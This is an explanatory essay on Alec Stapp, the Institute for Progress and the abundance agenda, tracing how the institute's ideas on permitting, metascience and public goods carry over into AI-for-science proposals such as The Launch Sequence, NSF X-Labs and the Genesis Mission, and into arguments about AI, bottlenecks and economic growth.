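# Alec Stapp's abundance and progress agenda applied to artificial intelligence

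## Alec Stapp, the Institute for Progress and the abundance agenda

Alec Stapp is an American policy analyst and co-chief executive of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, D.C., that he founded with Caleb Watney in January 2022. IFP aims to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress. It belongs to two overlapping movements, progress studies and the abundance agenda, whose members believe that policy causes many of the shortages and slowdowns in rich countries and that better policy can undo them. IFP's first essay mentioned artificial intelligence only as a passing example, but AI now accounts for a good part of what the institute publishes. IFP's positions on AI rely on arguments that Stapp and Watney first made about laboratories, visas and power plants.

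### Career, fields of work and funders

In a July 2022 interview for McKinsey Global Institute, *Forward Thinking on progress in science funding, immigration, and biosecurity*, Stapp recalled studying economics and mathematics at the University of Arizona and then joining friends at an education start-up, reading economics blogs throughout. He moved to Washington in 2017. After a master's degree at George Mason University, with part-time research at its affiliated think tank, the Mercatus Center, he worked at the Niskanen Center and then, from March 2019, at the International Center for Law and Economics, where his subjects included antitrust and data privacy. He came to IFP from the Progressive Policy Institute, where he was director of technology policy. Watney also came from there, having directed its innovation policy. His Federation of American Scientists biography, *Caleb Watney*, lists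 AI among the technologies he covered.

The two wanted a new institution because old ones are hard to change. Stapp told his interviewer that a think tank that fought over an issue in the 1990s is reluctant to let a newcomer reverse its position. They also wanted staff who do the research, talk to journalists and visit congressional offices themselves, whereas most think tanks split those jobs among departments.

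The Institute for Progress chose its subjects using a test borrowed from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. An issue has to be important, neglected and tractable, which for Stapp means politically achievable. The institute started with three subjects that met the test: high-skilled immigration, biosecurity and metascience, the study and reform of how science is funded, organised and rewarded. Its *Team* page now lists five fields, with biosecurity widened to biotechnology, and infrastructure and emerging technology added. AI falls mainly under emerging technology.

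Metascience is the least familiar of these, and one of Stapp's proposals illustrates it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) or the National Science Foundation would fund a random sample of grant applications that had narrowly failed, then compare the resulting citations and patents with those from applications that had narrowly succeeded. If the two groups did about equally well, the selection process would be adding little despite the paperwork it requires. New Zealand ran a pilot of this kind and, by Stapp's account, found almost no difference.

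Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, provided much of IFP's initial funding. It awarded $2,215,000 in October 2021, three months before the launch, according to its grant record, *Institute for Progress*. *Institute for Progress General Support (2023)* records three later grants totaling $9,341,660 over three years. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Institute for Progress*, by Pablo, also lists $480,000 from the Future Fund and money from Emergent Ventures, Sam Bankman-Fried, and Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. IFP also names the Sloan and Smith Richardson foundations and Arnold Ventures as funders. It accepts nothing from corporations or foreign governments, so no AI developer pays for its advice on AI. The rule does not cover individual donors with interests in technology. Open Philanthropy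 also funds work on the risks of advanced AI.

### Two movements

Progress studies is the study of what causes scientific, technological and economic progress and how to get more of it. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison called for the field in a 2019 article. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference*, most of the first reactions were negative, and critics pointed out that historians already studied progress and business schools already studied innovation. Stapp, summarising Cowen and Collison in 2022, compared the new field to medicine and existing fields to biology. Doctors study the body to treat it, and a field meant to speed up progress likewise needs practitioners and institutions. He described IFP as one such institution.

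The abundance agenda is the view that policy causes many shortages, and that government should make it easier to build and invent. The journalist Derek Thompson introduced the phrase in January 2022 in an *Atlantic* article, "A Simple Plan to Solve All of America's Problems". Writing during that winter's shortage of COVID tests, he argued that the country was also short of houses, doctors and clean energy. *Will Anyone Vote for Abundance?* (2024), from the Foundation for American Innovation, traces the article's influence. Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* called the centre-left version supply-side progressivism, which means raising the supply of essential goods as well as subsidising demand for them. For example, a rent subsidy in a city that forbids new flats tends to raise rents.

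Berger and Reid (2025), in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, describe abundance as explicitly about policy and progress studies as dealing more with the underlying work in science, innovation and entrepreneurship. IFP uses the methods of Washington policy work to pursue questions that come largely from progress studies.

### "Progress Is a Policy Choice"

Stapp and Watney set out their case in *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), published the day they launched the Institute for Progress. The paper begins with signs of a slowdown. Productivity growth had been declining since the 1970s. A subway extension in New York cost up to 15 times as much per kilometre as one in other cities. American life expectancy had stalled for years before the pandemic, then fallen further than at any time since the Second World War. Researchers leading grant-funded projects reported spending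 44% of their time on grant paperwork and upkeep, and their average age at the NIH had risen from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008.

They blamed institutions, arguing that over fifty years the United States had added veto points (stages at which someone can block a decision) at nearly every level of government, failed to invest in state capacity (a government's ability to accomplish its own policy goals), and let polarisation raise the stakes of every dispute. In a later review for American Affairs, Stapp counted himself among the policy wonks who care most about state capacity.

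Stapp and Watney also argued that policy can be a catalyst, and this half of their argument separates IFP from plain deregulation. They wanted government to fund research (push) and promise rewards for results (pull). One pull mechanism is the advance market commitment, in which a buyer commits to buying a product that does not yet exist. Their model was Operation Warp Speed, the federal COVID vaccine programme. Stapp says the government spent roughly $16 billion on vaccines and treatments, backed three vaccine technologies with two companies for each, and had vaccines in use in under a year.

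Stapp and Watney documented the symptoms more thoroughly than the cause. One of their examples is wrong as worded. They asked why no new nuclear plant had opened since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, but dozens of reactors came into service after that date, most of them ordered earlier. Stapp himself raised a larger difficulty six months later. Asked what worried him most about progress, he said that ideas may be getting harder to find because researchers pick the easiest ones first. He cited work by the economist Nick Bloom and colleagues, from which he recalled that each doubling of innovation in a field takes eight times as many researchers. Stapp thought this was probably most of the explanation, in which case institutions that work 10, 20 or 30% better might not be enough. He briefly named AI as one reason for optimism. On this reading, AI matters to the progress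 movement beyond its uses in any one industry because it might multiply research effort, which better grant rules can do only modestly.

The essay's other lasting idea is path dependence, meaning that the order in which technologies are built affects which outcomes are later possible. Stapp and Watney applied it first to geography. They argued that today's systems are partly accidents of history, and that when a country develops a technology, its norms on free speech, open research or censorship shape what the rest of the world adopts. They wanted that country to be the United States, which they saw as the only big, immigrant-friendly liberal democracy. Their biosecurity plans apply the same premise to timing. Wastewater monitoring, genetic sequencing and spare vaccine factories are far more useful if they exist before the next pathogen arrives than if a government starts on them afterwards.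 The essay mentions AI in only one line, about models that were revealing "the secrets of the molecular world".

### Environmental review

Stapp's most developed account of how policy blocks building is about the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969. He wrote it with Brian Potter, an infrastructure fellow at IFP, as *Moving Past Environmental Proceduralism* in Asterisk, which IFP dates to April 2024. Courts found NEPA's aims too vague to enforce. Its force came from a last-minute addition, which hardly anyone in Congress noticed, requiring federal agencies to write a "detailed statement" of the likely environmental effects before any major action. In 1971 a federal court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, that agencies had to comply strictly and could not just write the statement and file it away.

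Stapp and Potter call NEPA a procedural law because it prescribes steps and leaves the outcome open. A substantive law such as the Clean Air Act limits the pollution itself. Under NEPA, an agency that has properly studied a project's effects may approve it even if the effects are bad, so an opponent has little to gain by proving harm. The opponent can instead argue that the study left something out. If a judge agrees, the project waits while the agency studies the missing effect. With each such case, requirements grow stricter and statements grow longer, and a developer whose project could have survived a fair decision may run out of money or patience before getting one. *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, an IFP paper (Schifman, 2026), describes a cycle of agency review, lawsuit, annulment and renewed review that can trap a project for years.

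The burden often falls on projects that environmentalists want. Stapp and Potter report that review held up a controlled burn in the Six Rivers National Forest until the wildfire it was meant to prevent broke out. Geothermal companies drill in much the same way as oil and gas companies but lack the exemptions that those companies have won for exploratory wells. The R Street Institute's *How to Stop Environmental Review from Harming the Environment* quotes an earlier IFP paper from Stapp's list, which found that 42% of the Energy Department's active NEPA projects concerned clean energy, transmission or conservation, while 15% concerned fossil fuels. These figures cover only one department's caseload and do not measure how long projects waited.

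For contrast, Stapp and Potter point to the phase-out of leaded petrol and the cap-and-trade scheme against acid rain. Average lead levels in American children's blood fell by 95% between 1978 and 2016, after the government restricted lead in petrol and paint. A 2005 estimate put the acid rain programme's benefits at $122 billion a year and its costs at about $3 billion. Stapp and Potter therefore propose a price on greenhouse gases and tighter limits on fine particles in return for faster permits and a strict time limit on court injunctions.

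The story they consider the best illustration fits their thesis less well than they suggest. In the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group known for its NEPA lawsuits, tried and failed to build a clean paper-recycling mill in New York City. Its co-founder complained about permits under "strict rules governing things like clean air and clean water", which are largely substantive rules. Funding trouble, neighbourhood opposition and a $600 million suit from a construction company also contributed to the failure.

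Even writers who want faster permits question the distinction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What "Substantive vs. Procedural" Misses* (2025) cites California's state version of NEPA, which has substantive requirements (an agency may not approve a seriously harmful project if a feasible alternative exists) but still obstructs housing and transit. Adelman, Engels and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (2025), which counts as myths the beliefs that federal review causes most delays and that opponents routinely use environmental lawsuits as weapons. Stapp and Potter show convincingly how such delay can happen, but their examples cannot establish what share of all delay it accounts for, and the value of reform depends on that share.

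The law has also changed since Stapp and Potter wrote. Congress had already imposed page limits and deadlines on reviews in 2023, but Legal Planet's *Whither Permitting Reform for NEPA* (2026) judges these inadequate, and Stapp and Potter wanted to go further. *The Price of Speed* (Xuereb, 2026) recounts how the Supreme Court, the Trump administration and lawmakers of both parties then sharply curtailed NEPA in 2025. Anyone who now blames NEPA for a stalled power line or data centre therefore needs evidence from after those changes. IFP still wants more reform, and in October 2026 it described a new bipartisan bill as the most comprehensive so far.

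### Klein and Thompson

Stapp and Watney named Klein and Thompson as allies in their founding essay, in the same month that Thompson coined "abundance agenda". Thompson in turn praised the institute, though not Stapp himself. His reading list on abundance includes an IFP essay by Nikki Teran on preparing for pandemics, which he called "brilliant". In March 2025 Klein and Thompson published *Abundance*, in which they ask government to "build and invent more of what we need", as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Poverty of Progressive Abundance* (2025). That September IFP was among the groups behind the Abundance 2025 conference in Washington, as Barro (2025) reports in *Abundance Is a Bipartisan Project*. Klein gave the keynote and Thompson moderated a panel on clean energy, according to *Abundance (Klein and Thompson book)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Stapp once worked at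 the Niskanen Center, where, according to Lindsey (2025) in *The prehistory, present, and future of abundance, with Steve Teles*, many of the policy ideas behind the book took shape.

These links show that Stapp and the two writers have very similar ideas, but none is a conversation between Stapp and either writer, and none shows that the book drew on IFP's research. Thompson calls America's shortages "chosen scarcity", the reverse of Stapp and Watney's title. He told Publishers Weekly, in *A Path Forward for Liberals*, that reporting for the book had extended his thinking from housing and medical supplies to science and technology, where IFP began. Klein argues in 99% Invisible's *Build, Interrupted* that after a law passes, regulation, permitting, procurement and construction determine whether it succeeds.

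Klein and Thompson write mainly for liberals and Democrats, while Stapp and Watney set out to work with both parties. Stapp and Watney look for issues that get little press coverage, because they think Congress gets more done on those. Barro puts IFP on the centre-right, although both founders came to it from a centre-left think tank.

### Whose views on AI?

Alec Stapp's author page at the Institute for Progress listed twelve papers in August 2026, none of them about AI. The latest was from November 2024. Nine fell under infrastructure or biotechnology, mostly on permitting and pandemic defence. The others were the founding essay, a case for high-skilled immigration and a piece on SpaceX. Yet by mid-November 2026, three of the five papers in the spotlight on the institute's home page concerned AI: one on widening the American lead over China, one on preparing for automated AI research, and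 one on choosing problems for the Genesis Mission, the federal programme to speed up science with AI.

Stapp's colleagues do most of this work. Tim Fist directs emerging technology policy, an area where IFP also has several fellows, and the institute runs The Launch Sequence, a collection of proposed AI projects for science and security. As co-chief executive, Stapp shares responsibility for what the institute takes on, so its AI papers are good evidence of what he thinks is worth pursuing, but weaker evidence that he agrees with any particular recommendation. The sources for his own views are his interviews and posts, and an argument that appears only in an IFP paper should be attributed to the people who signed it.

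## AI for science: why it needs steering, and the projects proposed

*Preparing for Launch*, the August 2025 foreword to IFP's The Launch Sequence, is IFP's fullest argument about AI. Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Tim Hwang wrote it, and they thank Stapp, Watney and several others for feedback. They argue that AI could bring a golden age of science and growth, but that markets left alone will deliver parts of it late or never. They conclude that the US government should choose which uses of AI to speed up.

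### Why markets will not do it alone

Markets supply too little of a public good because many people can benefit from it without paying. A company that checks whether published studies replicate cannot charge everyone who benefits, and a drug company has little reason to test a treatment it cannot patent. Fist, Burga and Hwang expect firms to neglect such work even when AI makes it cheap. They also raise IFP's older complaints about policy: conservation groups can veto clean energy projects, drug approval takes years, and government agencies hold scientific data on computers too old to share it.

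They see a similar gap in defence. Coding agents that raise productivity can also search for vulnerabilities in power grid software, and systems that speed up medical research could help someone design a pathogen. AI developers have some reason to prevent misuse of their own models, but they may spend too little on it because most of the harm from an attack would fall on the public. Fist, Burga and Hwang estimate that technical research on misuse and misalignment accounts for around 2% of AI papers and receives roughly $100 million a year. They also criticise AI safety researchers for relying on restriction and giving too little thought to what happens if dangerous capabilities spread anyway.

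Stapp and Watney had applied path dependence to countries and to pandemic defences, and Fist, Burga and Hwang apply it to the order in which AI gains its abilities. A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the owner patch it or help a thief exploit it, so the harm depends partly on which of them finds it first. Fist, Burga and Hwang think policy can change the order, because AI improves fastest where training data are plentiful and few physical steps are needed. For example, a government that pays for data on pathogen detection can get better detection sooner.

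Fist, Burga and Hwang think the United States should do the steering because, with its allies, it leads in much of the AI supply chain, and because its private AI investment was more than ten times that of any other country. They support export controls on chips as a way to gain time. IFP (2026) estimated in its January update that America would have more than ten times China's computing capacity in 2026 if it exported no advanced chips, but that heavy exports of Nvidia's H200 could shrink or erase this lead. Fist, Burga and Hwang expect the lead to end eventually, and think the country will have wasted it unless it steers the technology in the meantime.

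### Precedents and principles

They offer three American cases as evidence that governments can steer a technology. President Roosevelt classified all fission research in 1942, and the United States later worked to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. John F. Kennedy warned in 1960 that as many as 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by 1964. Only France and China built weapons in that time, and only four more countries have done so since. The Human Genome Project put human DNA sequences in the public domain, which helped prevent broad patents on them. Operation Warp Speed is their example of defensive acceleration, or speeding up technologies that protect against a danger rather than restricting the dangerous technology.

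All three are successes chosen with hindsight. The government was the main funder or customer for each, but it is neither for AI. Fist, Burga and Hwang concede that general-purpose AI differs from all three technologies and that almost any public proposal looks small compared with private spending.

They draw four principles for policy. One is to exploit the jagged frontier, the uneven advance of AI that leaves it strong in some fields and weak in others. Another is to count what is lost when progress stalls. Until recently in history, half of all children died before adulthood. They cite a list by the grantmaker Jacob Trefethen of achievable medical technologies, including a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. They think earlier proposals to build protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones left out such gains. The other two principles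 are to redesign how science works, which leads to X-Labs, and to adapt to uncertainty while reducing it.

Fist, Burga and Hwang also argue for humility about forecasts, which is in some tension with the rest of their case. They recall that the graphics chips behind modern AI came from video gaming, and that Google's wish for better search results led indirectly to the transformer, the design behind almost all leading models. An official listing technologies to accelerate would probably not have included chips for gamers. They therefore recommend taking small steps, measuring capabilities closely, and sometimes waiting. For example, proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would be prohibitively expensive today, but better coding models could suddenly make it affordable. They would have the government hold off on the proofs but fix its slow software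 purchasing now, because slow purchasing will cause delays whenever the tools arrive.

### Where AI will advance first

Fist, Burga and Hwang expect AI to move fastest in fields where models can read the knowledge as data, someone can check a proposed answer quickly, and people can put the result to use quickly. Programming does well on all three, while particle physics does badly because its data come from slow, costly accelerator experiments.

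They apply the same test to security. A defender can install a software patch about as fast as an attacker can write an exploit, so speeding up defence may be enough. But a vaccine takes far longer to reach people than a virus does, so for parts of biology they want restrictions as well as faster defence, starting with checks on the companies that make DNA to order.

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are a good test of the forecast. Mathematical knowledge is already text, and software such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof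 code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof followed a day later, as OpenAI (2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

Fist, Burga and Hwang had some hindsight, since they already counted parts of mathematics among the accelerating fields in August 2025. Still, the scale of the results supports their emphasis on quick checking. Mathematicians have been slower to use the results, because they still have to understand them. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires a video of an author explaining each paper (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026).

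These results fit the claim about markets less well. A theorem is a public good, free for anyone to use, yet a private company produced hundreds of new results in pure mathematics. The market may supply more research than Fist, Burga and Hwang expected where the work needs little besides computing power and a developer gains from showing what its models can do. Their case is stronger in fields that depend on expensive measurements.

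### The Launch Sequence

IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) collects the projects meant to put these principles into practice. It began with 16 proposals by invited authors, and IFP added another, on delivering precision medicines, in May 2026. IFP looked for projects that companies were unlikely to take on alone and that could be finished or fully set up by 2030. The science half includes automated laboratories for discovering materials, a map of the mammalian brain, and a plan to open the Food and Drug Administration's records of failed drugs. The security half covers pathogen detection, protection of American AI against nation-state attackers, and hardware that can verify how AI chips are used.

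IFP's *A Million-Peptide Database to Defeat Antibiotic Resistance* (2025), by Maxwell Tabarrok, belongs to the science half. Antibiotic-resistant infections kill more than 1.2 million people a year. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some kill bacteria that resist ordinary antibiotics. A machine-learning model could learn which sequences do this without harming human cells, but it needs examples, and one of the best-curated databases holds just under 4,000. AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from just over 100,000 known structures, which a $764 million federal programme helped produce.

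Tabarrok argues that nobody has a reason to fill the gap. Anyone can copy a dataset, so a company that built one would keep it secret, while academics earn more prestige from striking results than from long tables that include the peptides that failed. The proposal asks the NIH to pay for the work in two phases:

- Merge the existing databases into one standard format, in less than a year and for perhaps less than $5 million.
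- Fund laboratories to make and test a million peptides, in less than five years and for less than $350 million.

A researcher with an automated pipetting machine can make up to 8,000 peptides in six days, and Tabarrok estimates that testing them would take about another week. At that rate, one machine would take just under five years to make and test a million peptides, and several working in parallel would take less. The cost ceiling assumes a retail price of around $200 per peptide, or $200 million for a million. Tabarrok notes that bulk methods can cost less than 1% of that, in which case most of the cost would be testing. The proposal gives no separate price for testing.

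Outside evidence supports part of this diagnosis. Santos-Júnior, Torres and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to predict nearly a million antibiotic peptides from the world's microbes, then tested 100 of them in the laboratory. They found that 79 were active, 63 of those against pathogens. Far more peptides have been predicted than tested, which supports Tabarrok's call for more measurements, but the high success rate suggests that models can already find peptides that work in a dish. NIH's *AI tool could speed antibiotic development* also describes huge numbers of candidates and the difficulty of choosing among them. A public database might therefore be most useful for its records of toxicity and failure.

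IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, is one of the security projects and concerns old software written in C and C++. These programming languages allow memory-handling mistakes that attackers use to crash systems or insert their own code. Such mistakes account for an estimated 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Rust, a newer language, enforces strict rules that catch them before the program runs. Translating even a moderately sized program into Rust used to take scarce specialists several person-years. Bradley and Sastry think AI has reduced that work enough that human review is now the slow step.

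Bradley and Sastry propose a focused research organisation, a non-profit with a single technical goal and a limited lifespan. Its staff would pick widely used open-source libraries that have few maintainers but good tests, translate them with AI, check that the old and new versions behave the same way, and persuade users to switch. It would aim to translate 100 million lines before 2030 for about $100 million. In their summary, Bradley and Sastry ask the government for the full sum, but in their detailed recommendations they ask for $50–75 million in public money and suggest that companies such as Google and Microsoft cover 30–40% of the total.

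They expect savings of about $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities and that each incident costs $4.8 million. Their inputs imply roughly one vulnerability per thousand lines of code. They also admit that attackers would shift to other methods, and that Log4j, their main example of an underfunded library, did not have a memory flaw, which means Rust would not have prevented that attack.

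The schedule is ambitious. Linuxiac's *Canonical Backs New Project to Translate Large C Codebases Into Safe Rust* (2026) describes a three-year research project, due to start in late 2026, on translating programs of up to hundreds of thousands of lines. Canonical, the software company funding it, evidently still considers reliable translation at that scale a research problem, whereas Bradley and Sastry expected to need little basic research. Coding models may well improve faster than the project's timetable assumes, but the translated code would still have to be reviewed and adopted.

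### From essays to funded projects

In January 2026 IFP turned the collection into a rolling call for proposals. Anyone can submit a pitch of 200–400 words. People whose pitches succeed spend 8–14 weeks developing a plan of under 2,000 words and receive $10,000 on publication, and IFP helps them find donors and a project leader. IFP also pays $1,000 for a successful referral or for an idea that someone else writes up. It claims no rights over the resulting inventions or companies. The call also added a third subject, adapting institutions, which includes government use of AI and people's bargaining power when machines can do their jobs.

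The original proposals were aimed mainly at the federal government, but IFP now also wants projects that philanthropy alone can fund. The OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and resilience against AI's risks, and IFP said donors were asking where such money should go. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, sits on the call's advisory panel. IFP takes no corporate money, but here it advises on spending tied to an AI developer.

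By IFP's own account, several proposals had made headway by then. Donors had announced a fund to buy the documents that companies file for drug approval, based on the proposal about the Food and Drug Administration's archive. Bradley had grants from IFP and others to explore founding a non-profit for The Great Refactor. Congressional staff were drafting a bill based on a proposal to automate the replication of studies. IFP also listed authors continuing related work at organizations such as RAND and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. This is weaker evidence, because they might have done that work anyway. IFP did not list the peptide database. The largest success it claimed was X-Labs.

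### X-Labs and the National Science Foundation

X-Labs are IFP's proposal to fund independent research organisations with flexible block grants instead of many small project grants. Watney wrote the proposal for The Launch Sequence. According to *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025), the government would fund 25 labs at $10–50 million a year each for seven years. The total would be $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion.

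"Progress Is a Policy Choice" had already criticized grant paperwork, but AI makes delays more harmful. Fist, Burga and Hwang report waits of up to 20 months for a grant. If AI let a laboratory do three months' work in one, it would lose five years of work at the old pace during that wait. AI research also needs large computing facilities and full-time engineers, which a small grant to one professor cannot fund. Fist, Burga and Hwang propose following the example of the Arc Institute and FutureHouse, independent non-profits that invest in shared equipment and large teams. Arc's Evo 2, released in 2025, can identify disease-causing mutations and design simple genomes.

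With block grants, a funder makes fewer, larger awards, so it loses more when it picks the wrong team. Watney acknowledged this risk to Zhang and said that a true experiment needs some way to fail.

In December 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Tech Labs, a programme worth up to $1 billion over five years, with $10–50 million a year for each organisation. Zhang reports that the agency planned to choose about three topics, give two to four teams per topic a nine-month trial, and then back one or two teams per topic. That would produce three to six labs, far fewer than Watney's 25. The awards use a flexible type of contract that exempts teams from the NSF's usual grant rules.

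On 14 May 2026, the date given in OrangeSlices AI's *Quantum, AI, and next-gen science at center of NSF's new $1.5B initiative* (2026), NSF relaunched the programme, which had not yet opened, as NSF X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over a decade. The total grew, but the yearly average fell from as much as $200 million to $150 million. NSF chose scientific instruments and quantum systems as the opening topics and later invited teams working on AI for physical systems. NSF also wants technology that private investors can take over, whereas Watney had proposed exploratory work in AI for science and told Zhang that the model should extend to basic research. The government has so far adopted Watney's way of funding science more fully than his focus on AI.

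IFP says that Watney's proposal inspired the programme and a bipartisan bill. Some influence is very likely, because NSF replaced its own name for the programme with IFP's and its yearly funding range is the same as Watney's. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the directorate in charge, has praised The Launch Sequence in a statement that IFP publishes with the collection. But NSF credits think tanks and metascience experts in general and does not name IFP, and the underlying idea has other sources. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* treats X-Labs as an expansion of focused research organisations, and The Scientist describes those organisations as a parallel concept. IFP has a strong claim to the name and probably to the size of the grants, but a weaker claim to the idea of funding teams outside universities.

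The link to wider White House policy is looser still. In July 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, published a report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, which warns that AI will slow down in "the bottleneck of institutions and systems built for the last century". He recommends X-Labs, faster grants and metascience units inside the funding agencies, and IFP supports all three. Ray writes in *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* that the report brings together ideas that had circulated for years among people who study science funding. This overlap does not show that Kratsios took the ideas from IFP.

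Stapp responded to the White House plans in Fortune. According to the summary in IFP's July update (IFP, 2026), he praised the experiments in science funding but argued that the report had missed America's biggest advantage, its ability to attract and keep scientists from around the world. High-skilled immigration was one of IFP's three founding subjects, but Fist, Burga and Hwang say little about it in their case for AI. Stapp's comment connects immigration to that case, since new research organisations still need staff.

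### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme meant to make American research twice as productive and influential in ten years. The Department of Energy leads it and has set 26 challenges, from fusion power to forecasting water supplies. The department also plans a shared platform of data, models, supercomputers and automated laboratories.

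Writing for IFP in July 2026, Dan Turner-Evans supported the programme but thought it had too many aims. The president's order compares it to the Manhattan Project, which, Turner-Evans points out, had one goal. He argued that the department should decide whether the challenges or the platform matter more, keep only a handful of priorities, and set numerical targets for them. The nuclear energy challenge already aims to halve the time it takes to deliver reactors and cut operating costs by more than half. Turner-Evans also wants the department to concentrate on work where government has an advantage, such as classified research, the electricity grid and data from particle accelerators, and to think hard before building models or automated laboratories that companies are already developing. *Preparing for Launch* likewise argues that public money should go where private money will not.

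Turner-Evans acknowledges that narrowing the list would be hard, because each national laboratory has members of Congress who want it to share in the money. Federal agencies then committed more than $5 billion to the mission across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). With so many projects, the programme does not appear to have been narrowed to a few priorities, although several projects can serve one goal.

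It is also unclear how much of the money is new. Turner-Evans found that most of the mission's earlier funding came from the Energy Department's regular budget, and that the House had signalled it would not provide the $1.2 billion requested for a new office to support the work. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that, on the day the $5 billion became public, Kratsios told lawmakers overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. If AI projects grow inside a shrinking budget, other research will lose funding, including the slow measurement work that produced the data for AlphaFold.

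## AI and economic growth: bottlenecks, power and permits

A bottleneck is a slow step that limits a whole process however fast the other steps become. The slow laboratory measurements that AI models learn from are one example. The abundance case about AI and growth applies this idea to the whole economy. As AI makes some work fast and cheap, the gains increasingly depend on laboratories, regulators, power lines and visas. The arithmetic is sound, but it supports IFP's reforms only where policy can change the slow step.

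### Stapp on growth, debt and jobs

Stapp discussed AI and growth in June 2025 on the podcast Founders in Arms. The episode's description, Metacast's *How Washington Really Works* (2025), paraphrases him. According to this description, he explained why cutting research spending, which is less than 3% of the federal budget, would barely reduce the national debt, and why abundant energy matters for everything from AI to transport costs. The chapter list pairs worries about the debt with "productivity growth solutions". The description is imprecise in places; for example, it calls X-Labs Stapp's proposal, although Watney wrote it.

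Growth helps with debt by enlarging the economy that has to pay for it. An economy that grows 3% a year for 20 years ends up about 22% larger than it would at 2%. A debt equal to a full year's output at the slower rate would equal only 82% of a year's output at the faster one. Cutting research could even increase debt relative to the economy, if the lost research would have raised growth. In practice the benefit of faster growth would be smaller than this example suggests, because faster growth tends to push up interest rates and because Social Security benefits rise with wages.

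About five minutes of the 51-minute interview dealt with AI's disruption of the economy and "the care economy transition", as it is labelled in the chapter list. Economists have a standard reason to expect such a shift, called Baumol's cost disease. When machines make goods and office work cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on services that still need a person, such as looking after children or the elderly, and jobs move into those services. Governments pay for much of this care, so the shift would increase public spending while higher productivity helped to fund it.

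### Why AI could make reform more valuable

A simple example shows why an abundance advocate would expect AI to raise the value of reform. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That part now takes 8 days and the other 20 days do not change, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. If a reform then halves those 20 days, the project takes 18 days, about 5.6 times faster than at the start. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project could run only 5 times faster without the reform and 10 times faster with it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

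| Speed of the AI part (illustration) | Days without reform | Days with reform | Extra speed from the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 90 | 11% |
| Ten times faster | 28 | 18 | 56% |
| Instant | 20 | 10 | 100% |

The reform saves ten days in every row. For a laboratory that starts each project when the last one ends, it would increase the number of completed projects by 11% without AI and by 56% with AI. In 2022, Stapp worried that institutions 10, 20 or 30% better might not be enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If AI speeds up most of the work, modest reforms would help more than he feared.

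The calculation assumes that the steps follow one another and that reform can halve the time the slow ones take. Reform can shorten the wait for a grant, but not the time cells take to divide. AI may also lengthen the slow steps. If it helps researchers write five times as many grant applications and the funder hires no more reviewers, applicants will wait longer for decisions.

In an interview with Hanania, *Thinking About Influence in DC*, Stapp said that friends in Silicon Valley often see Washington as mostly a barrier to innovation, which he called "misguided, or at least a distorted view". In his account, reform can mean funding laboratories as well as removing rules. This matters for the illustration because many slow steps need money more than permission.

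### Evidence from laboratories and firms

The best recent evidence on research comes from *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

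This roughly matches the illustration, though on a much smaller scale. Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week would let a scientist do about a fifth more work, far less than a tenfold gain on most of it. Scientists also estimated the hours themselves, in a study by companies that sell AI. A longer list of untested ideas may partly reflect weaker ideas, since AI makes them easy to produce. The survey does not show how much of the delay in testing comes from policy. Some of it comes from a shortage of equipment and staff, which X-Labs or the Genesis Mission might relieve, and some from the time an experiment takes.

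Businesses have changed less than laboratories. Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of US firms use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of US employees use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Profit is an imperfect measure, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers. Still, large gains across the economy would be hard to reconcile with so many companies reporting no effect.

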